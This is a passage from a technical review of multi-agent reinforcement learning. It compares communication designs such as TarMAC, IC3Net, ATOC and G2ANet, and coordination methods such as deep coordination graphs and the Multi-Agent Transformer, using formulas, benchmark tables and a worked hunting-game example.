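| Traffic junction, hard | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 |

In SHAPES, attention did no better than averaging when every agent was looking for red, which makes sense because the position of a red shape is useful to all of them. When two agents were looking for red, one for green and one for blue, each needed only some of the messages, and attention came out 3.4 points ahead. That difference is about the size of its own standard error, so it is only weak evidence for attention. In one episode, agent 4, which was looking for blue, gave a high weight to agent 2 as agent 2 passed over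 blue, and agent 4 later reached that spot.

House3D doesn't fit this explanation well, since all four agents there had the same target and attention still scored 4.6 points higher. Attention also shortened the search to an average of 82.5 steps, from 101.3 with averaging. Communicating at all shortened the search more, since agents without messages took 186.5 steps.

On the hard junction, TarMAC led CommNet by 5.7 points, a little more than one standard error. A second round of messages raised TarMAC's success rate from 84.6% to 97.1%, a gain of about three and a half standard errors, and a third round brought no further gain. The second round therefore brought the biggest improvement, but Das and colleagues do not report a two-round CommNet, so their results don't show whether that improvement depends on attention. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026)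 compares one round with two for five designs, including CommNet and TarMAC, on a small junction with five cars. The second round improved the final success rate for most of them, so its benefit probably isn't specific to attention.

On the hard junction, TarMAC did almost as well with a message vector of one number as with 64. Das and colleagues suggest that agents can encode several meanings in different ranges of a single number. The keys may also help, because they affect how much of that number each receiver gets.

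*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) still weights messages with queries and keys. It adds an auxiliary training loss because its authors suspected that messages learned by attention alone would not be rich enough for complex tasks.

### Deciding whether to send

TarMAC's weights determine how much a receiver uses each message, but every agent sends at every step. An agent may do better to stay silent, for instance when a rival can hear it or when sending is expensive. IC3Net (Individualized Controlled Continuous Communication Model) gives each agent a gate for this. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, start from a recurrent CommNet and add a small network that outputs g_j = 1 (send) or 0 (stay silent) from agent j's hidden state. The other agents then receive

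c_j = (1/(J−1)) C Σ_{k≠j} g_k h_k

where J is the number of active agents and C is a learned matrix. A silent agent contributes zeros but still counts in the division.

The gate's output is either 0 or 1, so the training signal cannot flow back through it as it does through a continuous message. Singh and colleagues instead treat the gate as one more action and train it with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more probable when the return that follows is high. They also train each agent on its own reward instead of the team average. This lets the same design work in competitive games and makes it easier to tell which agent's behaviour led to the reward.

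Singh and colleagues tested the gates on a grid where predators search for a stationary prey that can also send messages. The prey earns a reward until a predator finds it, and it learned to stay silent. When the predators earned more if others joined them, they sent messages almost all the time. When they had to share the reward, they rarely communicated, and they stopped once they reached the prey.

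Singh and colleagues fixed IC3Net's gate open in its best-known tests, on the traffic junction, because cooperating cars nearly always need to communicate. The results are therefore not evidence for gating. The cars could not see each other, and IC3Net succeeded 89.3% of the time on the medium version and 72.4% on the hard one, compared with 54.3% and 50.2% for CommNet. Singh and colleagues credit the gain to individual rewards.

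Like CommNet's near-zero messages, a gate can't solve the three-car example alone, because it applies to every receiver at once.

Agents may also keep sending when nothing discourages it. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which one of five agents had a secret that the others needed for all 20 steps of an episode. One broadcast would have been enough. With IC3Net's gating and no penalty for sending, the informed agent still sent between 52 and 64 of a possible 76 messages, depending on how the receivers combined them. The paper's method, ECNet, subtracts a penalty for each message from the reward, which cut the number to about six in its best version. A penalty throughout training can make agents stop communicating before they have learned to send anything useful, so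 ECNet applies it in only half of the episodes and tells the agents which kind of episode they are in.

Vijay and colleagues also tried a separate gate for every pair of agents, so that a sender could choose its recipients. In a game with three pairs of partners, the informed agents learned to send only to their partners. These pairwise gates can reduce the number of messages delivered, which TarMAC's weights can't, but the sender needs some information about the other agents before it sends, which the environment provided in this game.

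*When to Communicate* (2026) criticised IC3Net's gate as a black box because it learns from reward alone and has no explicit measure of uncertainty. The paper proposes opening the gate when the agents' beliefs about the situation differ enough.

### Forming groups

*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) introduces ATOC, short for attentional communication, which was designed for teams of 50 or more agents. ATOC trains its gate on an estimate of how much communicating helps. The gate, called the "attention unit", is a small classifier that takes an agent's own hidden vector, which encodes its observation and intended action, and outputs the probability that the agent should start communicating. Despite its name, the unit doesn't weight the other agents.

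An agent that starts a communication group, called the initiator, selects a limited number of nearby collaborators, preferring those that no other initiator has picked. The group lasts for a fixed number of steps, 15 in the experiments. A bidirectional LSTM, which processes a list in both directions, combines the members' vectors and returns an updated vector to each. An agent in two groups communicates in each in turn, so information can spread between them.

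The classifier learns from the critic. For each group, Jiang and Lu compute the average gain in Q from communicating:

ΔQ_i = (1/|G_i|) Σ_{j∈G_i} [ Q(o_j, a_j) − Q(o_j, ā_j) ]

Here G_i is the group, a_j is the action agent j chose with the group's information, and ā_j is the action it would have chosen alone. At the end of the episode, the gains are rescaled so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and the classifier is trained to predict the rescaled values. The targets are therefore relative to the other gains in the episode. If the gains were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the targets would be 0, 0.5 and 1, even though communicating helped every time.

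In a version of Cooperative Navigation with 50 agents and 50 landmarks, ATOC agents occupied 92% of the landmarks, agents that never communicated occupied 22%, and CommNet agents occupied 12%. When Jiang and Lu turned off the trained ATOC agents' communication, those agents occupied 40%. With communication on, the trained agents occupied 89% of the landmarks when tested with 100 agents and 100 landmarks, without retraining.

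These results are good evidence that small local groups work better than averaging 49 messages. They provide less evidence about the classifier, since Jiang and Lu did not test groups that formed at fixed intervals whether or not the classifier recommended them. Agents also join groups based on distance, so in the junction, a nearby car on an irrelevant road could take the place of a more distant car on the crossing road.

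### Removing agents before weighting the rest

G2ANet is a two-stage attention network that uses gates to keep or drop each sender for each receiver, then weights the senders that remain. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network*, argue that softmax can't identify irrelevant agents, because each weight depends on the other agents' scores and none is exactly zero, so irrelevant agents dilute the influence of important ones.

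In the hard stage, a bidirectional LSTM takes the pairs (h_i, h_j) for all other agents j as a sequence and outputs a gate g_ij of 0 or 1 for each. Liu and colleagues chose a network that processes the whole list because whether agent j matters to agent i can depend on a third agent. But the order of the list can affect the gates, so the design loses permutation equivariance.

To train the gates, they use the Gumbel-softmax. This adds random noise to the score of each option, divides by a temperature and applies a softmax. At a low temperature the outputs are close to 0 and 1, but they still change smoothly with the scores, so the training signal can get through. The soft stage then computes query–key weights, and the receiver adds up the messages:

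x_i = Σ_{j≠i} g_ij α_ij h_j, with α_ij proportional to exp( g_ij q_i·k_j )

The formula does not fully solve the problem that Liu and colleagues describe. A closed gate sets a sender's score to 0, but since e⁰ = 1, that sender still takes a share of the softmax. If one relevant car has a score of 2 and the gates have removed nine others, the relevant car's weight is 7.389/16.389 = 0.451, the same as it would be without gates if the other nine had scores of 0. The nine cars' messages no longer reach the receiver, but the relevant one is still diluted. Leaving the removed agents out of the softmax would give the relevant car a weight of 1.

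Liu and colleagues compared GA-Comm, which uses G2ANet in the policy, with two other designs on the traffic junction with no vision. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version of the task | GA-Comm | IC3Net | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 5 cars | 99.7 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Medium, 10 cars | 97.6 | 90.8 | 78.8 |
| Hard, 20 cars | 82.3 | 70.9 | 6.5 |

GA-Comm adds both gates and weights to what IC3Net does, and the comparison leaves out TarMAC, so it can't show whether the gates were necessary. The CommNet figures also need caution because a baseline's score can depend heavily on who trains it. Singh and colleagues reported 50.2% for CommNet on the hard version, also with no vision. A second experiment is more informative about the gates. Liu and colleagues put G2ANet in a critic and compared it with MAAC, which has only soft weights, in a chase with five predators. G2ANet learned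 more slowly at first but ended with a higher reward.

Later designs also combine selection with weighting. MAGIC, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, uses a scheduler to decide when agents communicate and with whom, then weights the incoming messages by attention. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes a score between 0 and 1 for each pair, uses the scores to mask messages, and feeds the remaining messages into attention inside a transformer policy.

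### Why softmax leaks

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a TarMAC agent that sends a message always gives some information to every agent on the channel. Das and colleagues call this leakage and consider TarMAC poorly suited to competition for this reason. The leakage can also be large because the receiver computes the weights. Rivals that train their own networks can learn queries that match the sender's key and give its message a large weight, and the sender can reliably prevent this only by staying silent.

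Das and colleagues therefore replaced IC3Net's averaging of messages with TarMAC's attention and kept the gate. Each agent could then decide whether to send a message, and the receivers weighted the messages that arrived. Das and colleagues tested this combination on Singh and colleagues' predator–prey grid, where fewer steps are better.

| | 3 agents, 5 × 5 | 5 agents, 10 × 10 | 10 agents, 20 × 20 |
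|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 9.1 | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| IC3Net | 8.9 | 13.0 | 52.4 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC | 8.31 | 12.74 | 41.67 |
| The same, two rounds | 7.24 | not reported | 35.57 |

The gain is clear only on the largest grid, where results varied by about four to six steps over three runs. This table doesn't directly test the argument about leakage. The predators played the "mixed" version of the game, in which they neither gain nor lose when others find the prey, and there is no comparison with TarMAC without the gate.

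Softmax has a related problem when no message is relevant, because the weights still have to sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a network should respond only when a trigger appears. At all other positions, the trained softmax network put nearly all its weight on the first item in the sequence. A version using ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't require the weights to sum to 1, solved the task about as well with almost no weight on the first item. In TarMAC, an agent can put the unneeded weight on its own message.

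### Independent weights

Vijay and colleagues introduced TarMAC-Sigmoid after TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some of their experiments. It keeps the queries, keys and message vectors but computes each weight separately:

α_ji = σ( w · (q_i·k_j) + b ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

In this notation, j is the sender, i is the receiver, and w and b are learned scalars. A message that doesn't arrive gets a weight of 0.

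They suggest that softmax may interfere with gating, and the arithmetic supports this. In their TarMAC implementation, a missing message becomes a vector of zeros, which has a score of 0 and still receives some of the softmax weight. If one agent sends a message with a score of 2 and four are silent, its weight is 7.389/11.389 = 0.649. With 19 silent agents, it falls to 0.280. The sigmoid gives σ(2) = 0.881 in both cases (taking w = 1 and b = 0), because it uses only that message's score. For the same reason, the receiver doesn't need to know how many agents are on the team. CommNet needs that number to compute its average, and softmax needs every key before it can compute any weight.

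The results are mixed. This table gives the average return, out of 20, of the four agents that needed the secret, and the percentage success rate on a predator–prey task.

| | CommNet | TarMAC | TarMAC-Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, everyone always sends | 18.98 | 18.35 | 17.93 |
| Secret, gates trained with REINFORCE | 15.50 | 12.62 | 17.12 |
| Secret, gates trained with Gumbel-softmax | 12.32 | 4.58 | 12.68 |
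| Predator–prey, everyone always sends | 79 | 81 | 66 |
| Predator–prey, gates trained with Gumbel-softmax | 50 | 83 | 47 |

In the secret game, the sigmoid version did much better than TarMAC once most agents were silent, as the explanation predicts. On predator–prey, it did worse than TarMAC with and without gates, and its success rate varied by 36 points between runs even when every agent sent messages. TarMAC's 83% success rate there also relied on receivers reusing the last message they got until a new one arrived. Without this reuse, the gated TarMAC failed to train.

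Independent weights also have a problem that softmax avoids, because their total can grow with the team. As *Implementation of an Adaptive Transformer Accelerator for Accurate Outdoor Localization* (2026) explains, scores near zero give sigmoid weights of about 0.5, so the total is roughly half the number of items. A negative bias, b, can keep the total steady. With b = −ln 20, a score of zero gives a weight of 1/21, and the weights of 20 agents add up to about 1. But TarMAC-Sigmoid learns a single b during training, and with the same b and scores, the weights of 100 agents would add up to nearly 5. A trained network may therefore depend on the team's size even though the formula doesn't include it.

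### A transformer as the channel

The 2025 design MACTAS replaces the specialised message layer with a standard transformer encoder. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses the same module under the name POTIE. Each agent uses an ordinary recurrent network to turn its observations and past actions into a hidden state h_i of 64 numbers. The encoder takes all the agents' hidden states and outputs an increment z_i for each agent. The agent computes its action values Q_i from h_i + z_i, and during training a mixing network such as QMIX combines these into a team value.

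Each encoder layer applies query–key attention across the agents, then a small feedforward network to each agent separately. A layer is therefore one communication round, and the harder tasks used three. The agents share all the encoder's weights, so the number of parameters doesn't depend on team size. The encoder has no masks or position markers. Each agent's identity goes into its input instead, which preserves equivariance.

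The encoder's last layer starts with zero weights, so every z_i is zero at first and the agents behave as if they couldn't communicate. This keeps the policy from receiving random messages before training gradually adds information from the other agents. Removing the direct path from h_i to the action values lowered the win rate on one of the hardest SMAC maps from 88.8% to 59.4%.

MACTAS needs a faster channel than TarMAC because its agents have to wait for every layer's exchange before choosing an action, whereas a TarMAC agent using one round of communication can act at once and use the messages at the next step. A central unit can collect the hidden states and run the whole MACTAS encoder, or the agents can run it themselves and exchange vectors once per layer. If one agent can't reach another, the receiver gives the sender a weight of zero. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information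 for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) similarly uses a transformer only to process messages, but restricts its attention to the links of a communication graph.

Some teams will have no communication channel after training. For them, Wojtala and colleagues train a second policy that takes only the agent's own history as input and learns to copy the communicating policy's actions. The team acts on these copies more often as training goes on, so the communicating policy also learns from the situations they lead to.

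The copies succeeded almost every time on the Hallway task, in which three agents start in corridors of different lengths and must reach a shared end state at the same moment. They could probably do this by counting steps and leaving at a time fixed during training. Car 1 can't rely on a fixed plan like this because its own history is the same in scenes A and B, so a policy that copies the right action in one scene will copy the wrong one in the other.

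## What if an agent's best action depends on another agent's action?

The agents in the last section exchange information and then choose their actions separately. A MACTAS agent, for example, may receive three rounds of messages, but it still picks the action that maximizes its own Q_i. This works when an agent only needs to know what the others have seen, but it can fail when the right action depends on what another agent is about to do.

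### The catch game

Suppose two hunters have cornered a dangerous prey. Each either tries to catch it or makes one of four moves, and they act at the same moment. The team's reward depends on both choices:

| | Hunter 2 catches | Hunter 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 catches | 10 | −12 |
| Hunter 1 moves | −12 | 0 |

Both hunters see everything, so messages about their observations can't help. The best plan is for both to catch, and separate policies could carry it out, but it is hard to learn. Early in training the hunters act at random, so each catches one time in five. Catching then earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−12) = −7.6 on average, and moving earns 0.2 × (−12) = −2.4. If the partner catches with probability p, catching earns 22p − 12 and moving earns −12p, so catching is better only when p is above 12/34, or about 35%. Because p starts at 20%, each hunter learns to move, which lowers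 p further and makes catching even worse for the other.

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) uses a similar story of two hunters to explain this failure, known as relative overgeneralisation. The penalties from partners' random exploration outweigh the reward for coordinating, so the agents settle on an action that is safe whatever their partners do.

The sum that value decomposition uses, Q_1(a_1) + Q_2(a_2), can't represent the payoff table. If we fit the sum to all 25 joint actions with equal weight, the estimate for each joint action is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average of −3.44. The estimate is −7.6 − 7.6 + 3.44 = −11.76 for joint catching and −2.4 − 2.4 + 3.44 = −1.36 for joint moving. The best outcome gets the lowest estimate, so the agents never catch. QMIX fails too, because it requires the action with the higher Q_1 to be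 at least as good whatever hunter 2 does, but catching beats moving by 22 if hunter 2 catches and loses by 12 if hunter 2 moves.

A critic that takes both actions as input, as MAAC's does, can represent the reward of 10 for catching together, but the actors can still fail to learn to do it. If each agent catches one time in five, catching has an advantage under COMA's baseline of +17.6 when the partner also catches and −9.6 when it doesn't. The average is −4.16, so the actor learns to catch less often.

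### Giving each pair its own payoff

A coordination graph adds a payoff for each linked pair of agents, which depends on both of their actions:

Q(a) = Σ_i f_i(a_i) + Σ_(i,j) f_ij(a_i, a_j)

The utilities f_i already appear in value decomposition. With one link between the hunters, the payoff f_12 is a table of 25 numbers and can represent the 10 exactly. Older methods kept such a table or trained a separate network for every pair, which works only for small problems.

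Deep Coordination Graphs (DCG) computes all the payoffs with one shared network. A recurrent network turns each agent's history into an embedding h_i. The payoff network takes h_i and h_j and outputs a number for every combination of the two agents' actions. It is a pairwise function like the relation network in an Interaction Network, but it outputs expected return instead of a message vector. DCG runs it on both orderings of each pair and averages the results, so the payoffs don't depend on how the agents are labelled. DCG also averages over the agents and over the links, but the formulas here omit this.

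With 13 actions per agent, as on some StarCraft maps, each pair needs 169 outputs, and a training step updates only the one for the actions that the pair took. DCG therefore has a low-rank version:

f_ij(a_i, a_j) ≈ Σ_k u_k(a_i) v_k(a_j), with k running from 1 to K

Both u_k and v_k depend on both embeddings. At rank K = 1, the network outputs 26 numbers instead of 169, which is enough to represent the payoffs in the catch game. If each hunter has a utility of −12 for catching and 0 for moving, and the product term is 34 when both catch and 0 otherwise, then joint catching gets −12 − 12 + 34 = 10, and the other entries are also correct.

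### Finding the best joint action

With payoffs, an agent can no longer maximise its own term and ignore the rest. DCG uses an older algorithm called max-plus, in which linked agents pass each other lists of numbers. These are not the message vectors of the earlier sections. Agent i's list for agent j has one entry for each action that j could take:

μ_ij(a_j) = max over a_i of [ f_i(a_i) + f_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ_(k≠j) μ_ki(a_i) ]

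The entry for action a_j is the most that i, together with every agent whose numbers have reached i through its other links, can contribute if j takes a_j. In the catch game, hunter 1's list for hunter 2 has 10 for catching, since hunter 1 would then catch too, and 0 for each move. Hunter 2 adds its own utility for each action, which is 0 if the payoff table holds all of the value, and catches because that has the highest total. Hunter 1 does the same with hunter 2's list.

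If the graph has no cycles, the lists settle after enough passes and give the best joint action. If it has cycles, an agent's own numbers can return to it and be counted again, and the lists may never settle. Subtracting each list's average before sending it often helps. Either way, a pass takes far less computation than checking every joint action. Eight agents with six actions each have 1,679,616 joint actions, whereas one pass over all 28 pairs takes roughly 2,400 operations.

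The agents do this at every step while acting, so DCG needs either a communication channel or a central controller. DCG trains with ordinary Q-learning, using max-plus to find the best next joint action for the target.

### What DCG gained

Böhmer and colleagues tested DCG on a 10 × 10 grid where eight agents hunt eight prey. Two adjacent agents that catch together earn 10, and a lone attempt costs a penalty. With no penalty, DCG did as well as value decomposition. As the penalty grew, value decomposition became unreliable, and from a penalty of 1.5 it failed completely. At a penalty of 2, independent Q-learning, value decomposition and QMIX all ended with a return of 0, while every run of DCG with all pairs linked learned a near-optimal policy. (In the one-step game, a penalty of 2 would be too small to put random hunters off. On the grid, a partner is presumably next to the same prey much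 less often than one time in five.)

QTRAN, which learns a value for the whole joint action, could also solve the task but needed more training than DCG. Coordination graphs with a separate network for each pair learned very slowly, so parameter sharing mattered as much to DCG's success as the payoffs themselves. When only some pairs were linked, with the agents in a line, a ring or a star, some runs found near-optimal policies and others returned 0, perhaps because their early successful catches happened to involve agents without a link.

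Payoffs can carry information as well as coordinate actions. In a second task, one agent could catch prey alone, but a coin toss at each step set the reward to 1 or −1. Agents could see the result only near one random corner. Methods with decentralised policies could at best drive prey towards that corner. With DCG, one agent could find the corner, stay there and pass on the result through its embedding, which entered the payoffs of every agent linked to it.

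The StarCraft results were much less striking. The version with 169 separate outputs did poorly, and the rank-1 version performed about the same as value decomposition on almost all of the six maps. With an extra term for the environment's state, DCG matched QMIX. Böhmer and colleagues concluded that SMAC probably doesn't suffer from relative overgeneralisation. So a high win rate on SMAC is little evidence that a design can coordinate actions, which matters for several of the methods below.

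### Why dense graphs are hard

Linking every pair lets the value function represent more, but it makes the best joint action harder to find. Suppose each agent picks one of three colours, and each linked pair earns 1 if its colours differ. Finding the best joint action would settle whether the graph can be coloured so that no linked agents match. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. A graph that links all pairs can encode any such problem if the payoffs on the unwanted links are set to zero. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, show that even getting within a certain factor of the best value is NP-hard on these graphs. They also ran max-plus on complete graphs with random payoffs and found that it picked the best joint action less often as they added agents. In training, each mistake gives the agents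 worse experience and makes the Q-learning target wrong.

Their method, SOP-CG, uses only graphs without cycles, on which max-plus is exact. A tree over n agents has just n − 1 links, so 21 agents get 20 of the 210 possible pairs. To make up for this, SOP-CG picks a new graph at each step:

G = the allowed graph for which max over a of Q(a; G) is highest

Yang and colleagues treat the graph as one more action, chosen by an imaginary coordinator and trained with the same Q-learning error. One version gives each agent at most one partner, and a known algorithm finds the best pairing exactly. The other allows any tree and searches for a good one greedily. The method assumes that coordination is sparse at any one moment, even if every agent has to coordinate with every other over a whole episode. The paper gives no strong guarantee that the choice of graph converges.

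The test was a one-step game for 3k agents in k groups of three. Action B carries a penalty of 0.5, but if all three members of a group take it, the team receives a reward of 2.5. DCG had low returns from k = 5 (15 agents) upward. The tree version stayed optimal up to 21 agents, where it learned to place 14 links inside groups, the most a tree can.

SOP-CG also did much better than DCG on a sensor-scanning task with 15 agents. So did a version of DCG whose links were restricted to a fixed line, which happened to join neighbouring sensors. These results seem to conflict with Böhmer and colleagues' finding that linking every pair is the most reliable choice. Team size probably explains part of the conflict, since max-plus makes fewer mistakes with eight agents than with 15. The line's fit to this task probably explains part of it too, since the line did badly on other tasks. SOP-CG did well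 across the set of tasks.

### Attention weights in place of payoffs

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop the payoff tables and max-plus altogether. Their design, DICG, scores each pair of embeddings with a bilinear form and applies a softmax. The resulting matrix M of attention weights serves as a graph with soft links. Each layer then mixes the embeddings along those links:

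H′ = σ( M H W )

The rows of H are the agents' embeddings, W is a learned matrix and σ is a nonlinear function. DICG adds the result to the original embeddings. One version, DICG-CE, feeds the sums to the actors, so the agents must communicate while acting. The other, DICG-DE, uses the sums only in the critic.

Despite its name, neither version of Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs (DICG) has a term that depends on two agents' actions together, as a coordination graph would. In the catch game, its actors would still sample separately and face the same 35% threshold. DICG did reliably solve a predator–prey task with penalties, where an independent policy ended below the optimum. But a capture in that version of the task requires two predators to be next to the prey, so a predator that knows where its teammates are has most of the information it needs. Li and colleagues also found that a small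 classifier could predict one agent's action better from another agent's embedding after the mixing than before it, so the mixed embeddings do carry some information about what teammates are likely to do.

On the hard traffic junction, where cars see only one cell around them, the success rates were:

| Design | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Concatenated observations | 0 |
| Independent actors, ordinary centralised critic | 69.4 ± 4.9 |
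| DICG in the actor | 22.8 ± 4.6 |
| DICG in the critic | 82.2 ± 6.0 |
| DICG in the critic, all weights equal | 72.0 ± 1.3 |

Learned weights did about ten points better than equal weights. Actors given every agent's information did far worse, even though this can only add to what they know, so training must have limited their performance. On StarCraft, agents trained with DICG in the critic won 87% of fights of eight marines against nine, compared with 55% for DCG and 65% for independent actors.

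### Choosing actions one at a time

Agents can also avoid guessing each other's actions by deciding in turn. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba et al., 2022) does this with the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT). The network picks agent 1's action first, then agent 2's with agent 1's action as an input, and so on, though the agents still act simultaneously in the environment.

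The justification is an identity about advantages. Let Q(a_1, …, a_m) be the expected return when the first m agents take these actions and the rest follow their policies. Agent m's own advantage is

A_m = Q(a_1, …, a_m) − Q(a_1, …, a_(m−1))

Adding these up over the agents cancels the intermediate terms and leaves Q(a_1, …, a_n) − V, the advantage of the joint action. In the catch game under random play, V = −3.44. Hunter 1's advantage for catching is −7.6 + 3.44 = −4.16, and hunter 2's advantage for catching as well is 10 + 7.6 = 17.6. These add up to 13.44, which equals the joint advantage, 10 + 3.44. If every agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage given the earlier choices, the joint action must be better than average. The agents compare no more options than with value decomposition, but each agent evaluates its options given the earlier actions.

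MAT's encoder applies attention across all the observations and outputs an embedding ô_i for each agent, from which the network also estimates the return. The decoder applies attention to the actions chosen so far, with a mask that hides the later ones, then to the observation embeddings, and outputs probabilities for the next agent's action. Training minimises

L = −(1/Tn) Σ_m Σ_t min( r_m Â, clip(r_m, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

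r_m = π_new(a_m | ô_1, …, ô_n, a_1, …, a_(m−1)) / π_old(the same)

Here T is the number of steps, and Â is an estimate of the joint advantage at step t. This is PPO's objective with the earlier agents' actions as extra inputs. The clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a fraction ε in one update. During training, all the stored actions are available, so the network computes every agent's term in parallel. While acting, it has to run the decoder once per agent.

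This table gives win rates on four StarCraft maps. MAPPO is PPO with a centralised critic and, here, one actor shared by all the agents. The "no decoder" version of MAT replaces the decoder with separate actors.

| Units per side | MAT | MAT, no decoder | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 8 | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 9.7 |
| 8 against 9, mixed types | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 68.8 |
| 10 against 12, mixed types | 93.8 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 88.3 |
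| 25 against 25 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 90.2 |

The decoder helps on all four, by 3 to 13 points. MAT also beat MAPPO on most of the robot-control tasks that Wen and colleagues tried. However, none of these benchmarks isolates a problem like the catch game, and better action choices are only one possible reason for the gains.

### Why the order matters

Taking turns reduces the difficulty in the catch game but doesn't remove it. Hunter 2 can learn to catch exactly when hunter 1 does. If hunter 2 moves whenever hunter 1 doesn't catch, catching becomes the better choice for hunter 1 once hunter 2 joins more than 55% of its catches. But hunter 2 can practise this only when hunter 1 catches, and under random play hunter 1's advantage for catching is −4.16. The outcome therefore depends on whether hunter 2 learns to respond before hunter 1 stops trying to catch.

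Which agent goes first can decide such a race. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, give this game as a failure case for MAT:

| | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 1 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks A | 1 | −100 |
| Agent 2 picks B | 0 | 100 |

If agent 1 goes first, A is worth 0.5 to it under random play and B is worth 0, so it starts with a slight preference for the wrong action, and an unlucky −100 early on can make it almost stop choosing B. If agent 2 goes first, B is worth 50 to it and A is worth −49.5, so it quickly settles on B, and agent 1 then has a strong reason to choose B too.

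Zhao and colleagues blame biased credit assignment, because MAT trains every agent on the joint advantage Â rather than on its own advantage A_m. I think "biased" is too strong. Averaged over the later agents' choices, Â equals agent m's own advantage plus a term that doesn't depend on its action, and such a term, like COMA's baseline, has no effect on the average update. But the shared Â does add noise. In the catch game, when hunter 1 chooses to catch, its own advantage is −4.16, but Â is +13.44 one time in five and −8.56 otherwise. With few samples and large penalties, that noise could easily stop exploration early.

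Wen and colleagues reshuffle the order at every iteration, which their theory requires. Even then, the theory promises only steady improvement towards a Nash equilibrium, and in the catch game two hunters who both move are already at one, since neither gains by catching alone. Others learn the order. *AOAD-MAT* (2025) has the decoder predict which agent should act next, and *PMAT* (2025), as Zhao and colleagues describe it, samples an ordering by drawing agents one after another according to learned scores. Both methods have to search over the possible orders as well as the actions, which makes training more complex. (MAT's inputs can also depend on the order of the list, which is a separate problem that a later section covers.)

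### Which earlier actions an agent needs

In MAT, the last agent conditions on every other agent's action. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) studies when fewer dependencies are enough. It assumes that the team's value splits into payoffs over the links of a known coordination graph, and that every agent sees the full state. It proves that, under these assumptions, agent i needs the actions of exactly those earlier agents that have a link to i or to any agent after i. If no agent can do better by changing its own action, for any combination of the actions it sees, the joint policy is globally optimal.

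These actions contain everything about the earlier choices that still matters. Agent i can work out how each of its options will affect the agents after it.

Their example has three agents in a line, with links 1–2 and 2–3. The team earns 2 if all three pick action 0 and 1.2 if all three pick action 1. Agents that choose separately can get stuck at 1.2, because no agent gains by switching alone. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action and agent 3 sees agent 2's, agent 1 can switch to 0 knowing the others will follow. If agents 1 and 3 instead choose without seeing each other's actions, and agent 2 sees both, the team can still get stuck.

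The order in which agents choose their actions affects how many dependencies the theorem requires. In a star with one hub linked to nine other agents, if the hub goes first, each of the others needs only the hub's action, which makes nine dependencies. If the hub goes last, every agent needs the actions of all the earlier ones, which makes 45. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so Ding and colleagues use a greedy rule.

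On a complete graph, the theorem requires the same full dependence on earlier agents' actions as MAT. Dense graphs are still hard, but the difficulty is now in the policy. With five actions per agent, the eighth agent must respond well to 5^7 = 78,125 combinations of earlier actions. The policy must also respond well to actions that earlier agents never take in practice. In the catch game, hunter 2 must be ready to join a catch even if hunter 1 has stopped attempting one. An algorithm that covers every case, like the paper's table-based one, ensures this, but a network trained on sampled play may not.

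In small one-step games on stars, rings, trees and meshes, policies with either sparse or full dependencies reached the best outcome, while separate policies often got stuck at worse ones. The gains shrank on harder tasks. On a network of nine traffic lights, adding dependencies to QMIX and MAPPO helped only marginally. On the StarCraft map with 10 units against 12, QMIX with sparse dependencies beat plain QMIX, but the version with full dependencies did worse, probably because it had more to learn from the same experience. DCG did worse with sparse links than with all pairs linked. Ding and colleagues suspect that max-plus is less accurate on sparser graphs, but max-plus is exact on trees. I suspect the links instead, which they drew by hand for a game with no obvious graph.

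### Deciding together again

Running a decoder once per agent is slow for large teams. *Towards Efficient Collaboration via Graph Modeling in Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Yu and colleagues) introduces f-MAT, a 2025 variant that sorts agents into overlapping groups and produces all their actions in parallel. Each group has an embedding, initialized as the average of its members' embeddings. Groups gather information from their members in one attention step, and agents gather it from their groups in the next. For 144 agents on a 12 × 12 grid, with a group for every row and column, this takes 288 agent–group links instead of 20,736 agent pairs.

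In the grid task, each agent controls a gate, and traffic flows along a row or column only if all of its gates line up. f-MAT came close to MAT's reward on this task, while MAPPO and MAT without its decoder reached about 75% of f-MAT's reward on a 10 × 10 grid and 65% on a 12 × 12 grid. However, f-MAT's groups matched the structure of the reward exactly, and group size strongly affected the results. On 28 traffic lights in Monaco, with partly random groups, f-MAT matched MAT and trained faster. In a power grid with 20 generators, f-MAT was among the best methods and MAT was the worst. Fan and colleagues attribute MAT's poor result to irrelevant information from distant generators.

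f-MAT is fast, but in its training objective each agent's action probabilities depend only on observations within its reach, not on the actions other agents have chosen. It is therefore closer to the communication designs of the last section than to MAT, and would fail at the catch game in the same way.

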